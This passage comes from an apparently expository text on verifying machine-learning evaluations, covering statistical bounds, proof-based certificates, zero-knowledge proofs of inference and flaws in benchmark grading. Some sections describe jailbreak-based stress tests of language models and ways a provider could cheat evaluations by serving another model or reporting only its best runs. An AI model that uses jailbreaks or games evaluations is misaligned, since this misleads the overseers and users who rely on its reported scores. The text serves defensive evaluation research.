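| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.12 points | 0.19 points |

### Reusing a test set

The last column is for a developer who tries 100 models on the same images and publishes the best score. The winner probably scored best partly because it is good and partly by luck. For each model, the chance that the test overstates its accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), so the chance that this happens to any of the 100 is at most 100 times that. Keeping the total at 5% raises the margin for 10,000 images to about 2 percentage points.

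This correction works only if all 100 models existed before the developer saw any scores. Suppose 1,001 classifiers guess at random on a task with two equally common answers. The developer scores each on the same 10,000 images, reverses the answers of any that scored below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. Each classifier is now right slightly more than half the time on these images, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. The combined classifier scores about 60% on the test but 50% on new images.

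A margin for 1,001 models would be 2.2 points, far less than the actual gap of 10. That margin does not cover the combined classifier, which was not one of the 1,001 because its design depended on the scores. Each guesser could have been reversed or not, so there were 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible combined classifiers. Counting them all gives a valid but not very useful margin of 18.7 points. Developers who repeatedly adjust a model after looking at its test score do something similar less deliberately, and usually nobody can count the models they might have ended up with. The bound also assumes that the model does not depend on the test questions, so it does not apply to a language model that was trained on them.

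The 3/n rule has a similar problem. If a developer restarts the count after every error, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.2% will eventually classify 3,000 images in a row without an error, after about 200,000 images on average. The developer has to set the length of the test in advance and report the whole test. Repairing the classifier after an error doesn't avoid the problem, because the repaired classifier is a new model and needs a new test.

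### Very rare failures

For a system that runs continuously, n can count hours instead of images. The 3/n rule then requires three billion hours without a failure to support a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. One machine would need about 340,000 years to run that long, and 10,000 machines running in parallel would need about 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter requirement, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met it would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

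If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, faster testing cuts the expected testing time to 1.3 years. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing.

Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if failures can be assumed independent. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million, a rate that testing can feasibly establish. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Without that assumption, a developer would have to test the voting system for as long as a single program with the same required reliability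 to show that joint failures are rare enough. Three networks trained on the same photographs seem no more likely to fail independently than separately written programs.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest reliability can be justified scientifically. Proof has its clearest advantage here, because a proved property holds for a one-in-a-trillion input as surely as for a common one, provided someone can write the property down.

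### Machine-checked bounds

Counting possible models also gives a bound for a network scored on its own training data. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, built a system called MLCert around this idea and proved its theorems in Rocq. If H is the set of all possible weight settings and m the number of training examples, then

P(training accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε) ≤ |H| × e^(−2ε²m)

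Weights that take up B bits have at most 2^B settings, so |H| is finite. The theorem makes no assumption about the training algorithm, so the training software can be unverified. Bagnall and Stewart used TensorFlow to train two networks with ten hidden units each on 240,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection, and tested them on another 40,000. The bounds below have a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

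| Weights | Total bits | Accuracy on test images | Lower bound from training images | Lower bound from test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The more accurate network has the worse bound from training images because it has many more possible settings. The bound from test images doesn't depend on the network's size. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, getting a margin of ten percentage points from training data would require more than 500 billion independent examples. A separate test set is nearly always the better choice, but a training-data bound is still useful when data are scarce or nobody can be sure that the test set stayed untouched.

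Rocq checked the proof linking measured accuracy to true accuracy, but not the measured accuracy itself, which came from unverified scripts that fed in the images and counted the correct answers. The proof also takes two textbook inequalities from information theory as axioms.

Most of learning theory concerns infinite sets of models, for which counting fails. *Rademacher complexity* replaces the count with a measure of how well a set of functions can match random noise. To define it, we assign each of n examples a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs correlate most strongly with the signs, positively or negatively. The complexity R is the average strength of that correlation over all signs and samples. As with the random guessers, a set that can fit noise can also produce a good score by luck.

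*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* proves that if every function's values lie between −b and b, then

P(largest gap between sample average and true average ≥ 2R + ε) ≤ e^(−ε²n/2b²)

With the model's loss as the function, the gap is the difference between training error and true error. The Lean project also bounds the complexity of linear models. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most W and each input vector has length at most X, the complexity for n examples is at most XW/√n, however many weights there are. With X = W = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01. Writing the proof took over two years, partly because textbooks skip the conditions under which the largest gap over an infinite set has a well-defined probability. An earlier Lean project, *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), ran into similar difficulties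 with decision stumps, which compare one number with a threshold and are among the simplest classifiers.

None of these Lean results gives a useful bound for a large network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds such a network's error rate indirectly, using a second model that has a tight bound of its own. Whenever the large network is wrong, either the second model is wrong too or the two disagree. If the second model's error rate is at most 5% and the two disagree on at most 2% of images, the large network's error rate is at most 7%. The developer can measure disagreement on cheap, unlabelled images.

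### What stays assumed

Every bound so far assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will be used on. A proof assistant cannot check this assumption. The Lean theorem doesn't list independence as a hypothesis because the definition of a sample already includes it, so a reader who looks only at the stated hypotheses could miss it.

The independence assumption is easily violated. Suppose the 3,000 clean test images are frames from 100 short video clips, and the frames in each clip are so alike that the classifier gets either all or none of them right. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and the limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 3%.

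The other premises are that the developer fixed the model and the length of the test beforehand, ran the test as reported, and graded the answers correctly. The bound does not apply if the images the model sees in use differ from those in the test, as with the Belgian road signs. This problem is called distribution shift.

### Randomized smoothing and conformal prediction

Sampling can also support a claim about every image near a given one. *Randomized smoothing*, which Cohen and colleagues developed in a 2019 paper, builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

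Suppose the original classifier answers "stop" on a fraction q of all possible noisy copies, with q above one half. Moving the image a distance d shifts the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "stop" answers from the rest and the image moves straight towards it. The fraction then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. It stays above one half as long as d is less than

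radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

The developer can't run every noisy copy, so q has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the model answers "stop" on all 1,000 sampled copies. The reasoning behind the 3/n rule, with an error chance of 0.001 instead of 0.05, gives q ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 2.46, the radius is about 1.23. If the model answered "stop" on all of 10,000 copies, the radius would rise only to 1.60.

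If colour values run from 0 to 1, a straight-line distance of 1.23 allows all 12,288 values in the image to change at once by about 0.011 each, nearly three steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. It also allows much larger changes to a few values. The result covers every image within the radius, including any that an attacker designs, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the radius estimated from the sample is too large.

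The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the product has to use that classifier and perform all the extra runs. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) rejects the method for language models because each answer would take orders of magnitude more computation. *CluCERT* still adapts it to prompts in which an attacker replaces words with synonyms.

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. To make that probability 90%, a developer might take 999 labelled images, record how badly the model rated the correct class on each, and use the 900th-lowest value as a cut-off. For a new image, the set includes every class rated no worse than the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same source, its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the set includes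 it at least 90% of the time. The 90% is an average over images and calibration samples, and the rate could be much lower for stop signs than for speed-limit signs. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (2021) extends the idea from single predictions to whole programs with learned parts. Kaulen and colleagues note that the verifier NNV has a conformal mode for larger networks, but that this mode can give only probabilistic guarantees.

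### Certificates for families of prompts

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, using prompts that a program generates at random. The program defines the distribution exactly and draws each prompt from it independently, so the sampling assumption, usually the weakest premise, holds by design.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their version LLMCert-B. It gives a model the same request about different groups, for example a man and a woman, and a detector checks whether the answers differ in a biased way. In one experiment, each request was to complete one of 250 sentences about professions. For each sentence, the researchers drew 50 random prefixes, which they built from a known jailbreak (a text designed to get round a model's safety training) by mixing in parts of other jailbreaks and changing some tokens at random.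 They then used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 95% range for the probability of an unbiased result. The last column shows the average range over the 250 sentences.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Certified range, random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
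| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

These models are now old, but GPT-4's results show why testing on a distribution of prompts can reveal more than a fixed test. The original jailbreak almost never elicited biased responses from GPT-4, but random variations on it sometimes did.

With 50 samples, even a perfect result gives a range of 93–100%. Claude's average is therefore close to the best possible score, and the test could not distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 50 times. Each range also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so as many as a dozen of the 250 could be expected to miss the true value. The certificate applies to the detector's verdict, which matched human judgement in only 76% of cases, and a refusal to answer counts as unbiased.

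In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) generate questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as links between diseases and drugs. Their framework, first called QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C, picks a random chain of linked facts and asks the model where the chain ends. The prompt includes the text needed to answer, shuffled and mixed with distracting passages. The graph supplies the right answer, so grading is less of a problem than it is in tests for bias. Larger models did better, and shuffling and distracting passages consistently lowered performance.

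In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a small programming language for prompt distributions to avoid writing a new program for every property. They used it to generate driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that reads images. For right turns in the rain, the model's answers were wrong or unsafe with at least 90% probability. They also combined sampling, to handle the choice of prompt, with BEAVER, which handles the random choice of answer by putting guaranteed limits on the answers to a single prompt. At 95% confidence, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under their adversarial prompts.

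Safety is harder to guarantee for a whole conversation because risk accumulates with each turn. If a model has at least a 99% chance of responding safely on each turn, whatever came before, multiplying those probabilities guarantees only a 61% chance that it stays safe for 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by dividing conversations into types with separate bounds and tracking how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In tests on six models, observed safety was higher than the certified bounds.

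### An average is not a guarantee for every input

A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts a day. It also doesn't protect against someone who searches for prompts that fail. If one prompt in a billion makes the model reveal a password, random sampling will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. A bound over random jailbreaks has the same weakness, because real attackers don't draw their jailbreaks from the researchers' distribution.

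*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) gives a bound that does hold for every prompt, by adding a filter around the model. A second model, the guide, assigns each answer y a probability G(y) without reference to the prompt. The system draws an answer from the main model and rejects it if the main model finds it far more likely than the guide does, trying at most T times. For every prompt x and every answer y of N tokens,

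P(y given x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where k sets how strict the filter is. Suppose the guide gives a certain 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. With k = 2 and T = 4, no prompt can raise the chance of that answer above 2⁻¹⁵⁸. The inequality needs no assumption about where prompts come from and has no 5% chance of being wrong. But it limits each answer separately, and there are so many possible off-topic answers that their combined probability could still be high.

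## Proving that an evaluation was run as reported

The bounds in the previous section all assume that the developer ran the test and reported the result honestly. Anyone with the weights can check this by rerunning the test, but someone without them needs an attestation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for certifying that a reported score comes from the declared test data, a committed model and a specified procedure.

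### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Cryptographic attestations rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 illustrates this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Let

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]],  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The correct product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose someone claims that it is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which would be equal if C were correct.

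| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it picks out only the first column, which is correct. For any wrong product, a random vector of this kind catches the error at least half the time, so the chance that twenty of them all miss it is less than one in a million. If each entry of r can take two billion values instead of two, a single vector misses the error less than once in a billion tries. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while testing the product with one vector takes about 50 million.

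The test fails if the developer knows r in advance. A developer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column. The developer therefore has to fix every number before the checker picks r. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe a standard way to do this without the two exchanging messages, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The developer calculates the challenge r from a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything fixed so far, so changing any number also changes r unpredictably.

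Random checks also work for a whole computation. The developer's software encodes the record of the run as a polynomial, and the checker compares values at a few random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and more generally, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks from vastly more than d points, a false record will almost certainly give a wrong value at any point picked at random.

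### Equations, commitments and zero knowledge

These proof systems need the model in the form of an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Take a single ReLU unit with a secret weight w = 3, a secret bias b = −7 and a public input x = 2. Its circuit has three conditions:

- m = w × x, here 6 = 3 × 2
- z = m + b, here −1 = 6 − 7
- the pair (z, h) appears in a public table of ReLU values, here (−1, 0)

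The developer fills in all the values and proves that every condition holds. Because of the table, the developer doesn't need to express max(0, z) through additions and multiplications.

The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes cheating possible. Modulo 7, for example, 15 and 1 are equal, so someone could claim that 3 times 5 is 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving runs of language models, prevents this by bounding every intermediate value so that none can wrap around.

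A *commitment* to the weights is a short published value, such as a hash of the weights and a secret random number. It is binding, meaning the developer cannot find other weights that match it, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from it. Without a commitment, the developer could use a different model for each answer and still produce valid proofs.

A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the weights secret. From the proof, a reader learns only that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the stated outputs. The outputs can still reveal something about the model.

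### An attested score, step by step

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, assembled these parts into a procedure for attesting a whole evaluation. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the developer. The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer exports the trained model to the ONNX format, and the ezkl toolkit converts it into a circuit. The toolkit also produces a large proving key and a small verification key, and the developer publishes a hash of the weights.
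2. The developer runs the model on the test data in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
3. For each run, the developer generates a proof that weights with the published hash turn this input into this output.
4. The developer combines the proofs into a score.
5. Later, a user who receives an answer from the deployed model can demand a proof that weights with the same hash produced it.

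For the traffic-sign classifier, step 3 would give 10,000 proofs that all carry the same hash. The simplest way to combine them is to publish them all. Anyone can then check the proofs, compare the outputs with the labels and count 9,612 matches. Readers can also calculate scores that the developer did not report, such as a face-recognition model's accuracy for different groups of people. However, a competitor could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model.

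The alternative is a second proof that shows, without revealing the outputs, that all the individual proofs are valid and that their outputs give the stated score. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

South and colleagues measured the cost of proving a single run for eight models.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Proving key |
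|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 kB | 715 kB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 kB | 16 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 kB | 276 MB |
| Fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 kB | 4.1 GB |
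| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Checking a proof is quick, taking under three seconds even for the language model. The developer's main obstacle is having enough memory to hold the proving key. The resources needed to generate a proof depend more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but its proof takes about a twentieth of the time to generate.

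At these speeds, proving 10,000 runs of the convolutional network would take under nine hours on one machine. Proving each token the language model generates takes 46 minutes, so a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days. Several machines can share the work, but each would need room for the 219 GB key. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine at a network width of 512, which is narrow for a language model.

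South and colleagues' proofs also need a file of public parameters. In schemes of this type, anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create that file could forge proofs, so anyone relying on the proofs must trust the people who created the file.

### Linking the score to the deployed model

An attested score shows that a model with this performance exists, but not that customers are getting it, since the provider could save money by serving a cheaper one. Step 5 addresses this problem. South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the provider sends the answer immediately and delivers the proof later or only on request.

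A challenge guarantees only the challenged answer, but more random challenges make it more likely that a cheating provider is caught. If the provider used another model for 10% of its answers, 29 random challenges would expose at least one of them with a probability of 95%. The provider must not be able to predict which answers users will challenge. Users must also be able to prove that the provider sent the answers, for example because it signed them, or it could deny having sent the incriminating ones.

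An honest provider may also be unable to prove its answer, because the proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while the deployed version usually rounds decimals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the two versions can choose different ones. South and colleagues allow for this with accuracy bounds on the match between the versions.

### The cost for large language models

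zkLLM (2024) was the first system to prove runs of fairly large language models. Solberg reports that it took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds to commit to the weights. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days, a figure reached by multiplying the 803 seconds by 2,000. That seems far too high, because a transformer can recalculate all its next-token predictions for a finished text in one pass, and a single zkLLM proof covers 2,048 tokens.

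Work on generating proofs with ordinary processors has mostly used GPT-2. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, took about 22 seconds to prove a run of the smallest GPT-2 model, according to Solberg. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the same model with 16 tokens of text and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

In November 2026 two systems made it feasible to prove inference for much larger models on a single graphics processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Most of the figures for FlashProve below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the rest come from Solberg.

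| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
| Proving time | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for one sequence of 4,096 tokens |
| Computing compared with fast ordinary serving | 72 to 94 times | About 90 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB per request | 141 MB |
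| Checking time | 17 to 21 s | 19 s |
| What each proof covers | By default, one next token | Every token of the answer, including random choices and the stopping point |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a newer processor, and zkLLM also had to hide the weights.

Generating these proofs is now practical for some real evaluations. Sable can prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds. At that rate, a test with 1,000 such sequences would take about 18 hours on one processor and cost roughly $44 at the rental price Solberg uses, though the proofs would fill about 63 GB. FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours for 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers.

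Sable suits models whose weights are already public, because each proof reveals a little about the run. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct secret weights. FlashProve can handle secret weights. Neither system can yet prove a run in which an agent reads and writes hundreds of thousands of tokens. Sable ran out of memory on a sequence of about 32,000 tokens, and FlashProve limits requests to 1,024.

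The proof software can have bugs as well. The FlashProve team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and hides the weights, and wrote a slow reference checker that Lean has verified. The fast checker is ordinary C++ code that agreed with the reference checker on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

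### Secure hardware, auditors and spot checks

Secure hardware replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a chip. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, which can include the model, the questions and the grader. It then signs this hash together with the result. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the published evaluation program. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this approach for evaluations.

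Peng and colleagues rate the extra computation needed to use a secure processor as low. This approach can also protect both parties' secrets, because an auditor can send encrypted questions that only the processor can read. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to see the questions to prove the answers, so a secret test is no longer secret once it has been used.

Hardware attestation requires users to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's ability to keep secrets from leaking through signals such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Its main weakness is physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's description of its H100 processors excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection. A developer who attests its own score usually owns the machine and could attempt such an attack. Running the evaluation in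 somebody else's data centre reduces this risk.

An auditor who receives the weights can run the test directly. This takes about as much compute as the original evaluation, and the auditor can keep the questions secret from the developer. But the developer has to trust the auditor with the weights, and the public has to trust the auditor's report. An auditor who only uses the public service avoids the security risk of sharing the weights, but can't tell which model is answering.

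Rounding differences between machines make it harder to compare the auditor's run with the developer's. *DiFR* deals with this by comparing compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, two output tokens were enough for near-perfect detection of a model compressed to 4-bit weights.

Spot checks reduce the computation needed for proof by checking only part of the work. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small fraction of requests. Other methods check a random part of each run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to all the internal values of a run and then reveal those along random paths through the network. Committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds,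 compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the checker has to see the weights along each path and may miss a change that affects few values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves randomly chosen layers, and includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter model.

Song's method keeps the weights hidden and works with the rounded arithmetic that providers actually use. At its strictest security level, the default settings check 105 random samples from each of three parts of the record. If at least half of a part is false, the chance that every sample misses is at most

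(1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

A cheating provider can keep retrying until the random choices are favourable, but even after 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴¹. The method gives no such guarantee when less than half is false, and Song states that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be tolerable for detecting a cheaper model, but these settings are far too loose for attesting a score, because one token can decide a multiple-choice answer. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 691 samples per part and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

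| Method | What an outsider must trust | Extra cost | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking program | About 70 to 95 times ordinary serving | The weights, and with a second proof the individual answers |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer and the physical security of the machine | Low | The weights from the auditor, and the questions from the developer |
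| Rerun by an auditor | The auditor | About one ordinary run | The weights from the public, but not from the auditor |
| Spot checks of each run | The cryptography, and that any cheating affects a large share of the run | From milliseconds to minutes per run | The weights in Song's method, but not in Anchuri and colleagues' |

### What the developer can still choose

Even with a flawless attestation, the developer still decides which results to publish. Suppose a language model samples its answers randomly and has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. A typical run would score about 50, but the best of 20 runs would typically score about 59, and the developer could publish a valid proof of that run alone. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn of the same selective reporting in audits that rely on the developer's own documents.

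One remedy is for the developer to commit to a test plan before the evaluation, by entering the hash of the weights, the number of runs and the scoring rule in a public log and promising to publish every result. Readers can then see whether a result is missing and correct for the number of attempts. The random numbers should come from someone other than the developer. In Sable, for example, they depend on a value that the client supplies.

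A developer that publishes its evaluation plan can still run the evaluation privately first. This matters most when it also knows the questions, because it could train the model on them or choose a set that the model does well on. An outsider should therefore draw the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator or company could keep an unpublished benchmark and release only its hash, which would later prove that nobody had changed the questions. The developer has to see the questions to prove that its model produced the answers, so the next model needs new ones.

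The grader can be just as important, because a safety test might count every refusal as a success or use a second model that overlooks subtle problems. The plan should include the grader's code and, if the grader is a model, a commitment to its weights. Publishing the outputs lets others grade them again but reduces secrecy. Some graders are difficult to include in a proof. South and colleagues cite a programming test, where the proof would have to cover running the code that the model wrote.

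The proof may also concern a different version of the model. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If each position were independent, a 20-token answer would be identical only about 5% of the time. But different wording often leads to the same answer. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and a test of school mathematics. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

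The developer can test both versions and publish the difference, or serve the whole-number version to customers. Solberg's software for serving that version is as fast as ordinary 8-bit serving with one user at a time, and generates text at 79% of the speed of 8-bit serving with 32 users. Song's method avoids the conversion, but checks each step only to within a rounding tolerance.

Finally, customers rarely use a bare model. **The deployed system** may add hidden instructions, filters, search tools or a program that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The score could be too low for a product that adds a safety filter, or too high if the developer tested with a filter that the product lacks. Song proposes committing to the whole configuration, including number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. Any change then requires a new commitment and a new test. The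 commitment still does not cover results from outside tools, because what a website returns can change.

### Use by late 2026

Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists four intended uses. Regulators could confirm that hardware is running existing models and not training new ones, or that a provider serves only approved models. AI companies could detect tampering with their own servers, and users could check where a text came from. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in using such checks to enforce a pause on training, but warns against relying on them alone. These proposals mostly concern which model is running, but the same proofs could support a claim about the model's evaluation score.

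Hardware attestation is closer to everyday use, but companies use it for security. Noze describes Google checking machines' attestations against internal reference values. It also describes a design that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines that have started up with the expected software. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch". Noze writes that for production systems, the evidence a company can show an auditor is still a log, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not log model requests by default.

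## What a verified evaluation does not show about the world

Suppose a developer proves that its traffic-sign classifier scored 9,612 out of 10,000, and publishes every run it made. A car buyer wants to know how often the classifier will be right on the road. To get from the score to that answer, the buyer needs five more premises, and the proof covers none of them:

- The answer key is right.
- The model did not see the test questions in training.
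- The test measures the ability it is named after.
- The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
- The inputs in use resemble the test inputs.

### Errors in the answer key

If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most η. For example, if 200 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, the classifier that scored 9,612 answered between 9,412 and 9,812 items correctly. The lower figure applies if it matched all 200 wrong labels, and the upper figure applies if it was right on all 200 and was marked wrong each time.

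On difficult tests, η can be large. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question with help from AI models. The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions corrected only the reference reasoning, so the share of wrong answers is lower than one might infer from these counts. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version. Part of that gain could have come from using models to check the answers, but the experts made the final decisions.

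Translation can introduce errors too. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that reviewers judged only 20% of sampled items sound in a machine-translated Icelandic version of ARC, a set of school science questions.

Coding benchmarks use test programs instead of an answer key. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026.

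OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

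The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. Even so, the roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks may account for much of what models still appeared unable to do. Removing faulty tasks can also change how models rank, as it did in an automated audit cited in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026).

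OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. The total is much higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading setup. They found tests that rejected correct programs and tests that accepted incorrect ones. The instructions for one task implied that programs should report an application as "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". Another task required a cache but tested only its error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would pass.

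After an engineer corrected a task's instruction, a second engineer tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar rule for auditing a training set, which required auditors to reproduce every suspected test error by running code.

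An audit can put an upper bound on η by checking a random sample of the questions. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% with 95% confidence.

### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from large amounts of public text, which often includes tests and their solutions. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it invalidates the usual bounds on the true error rate.

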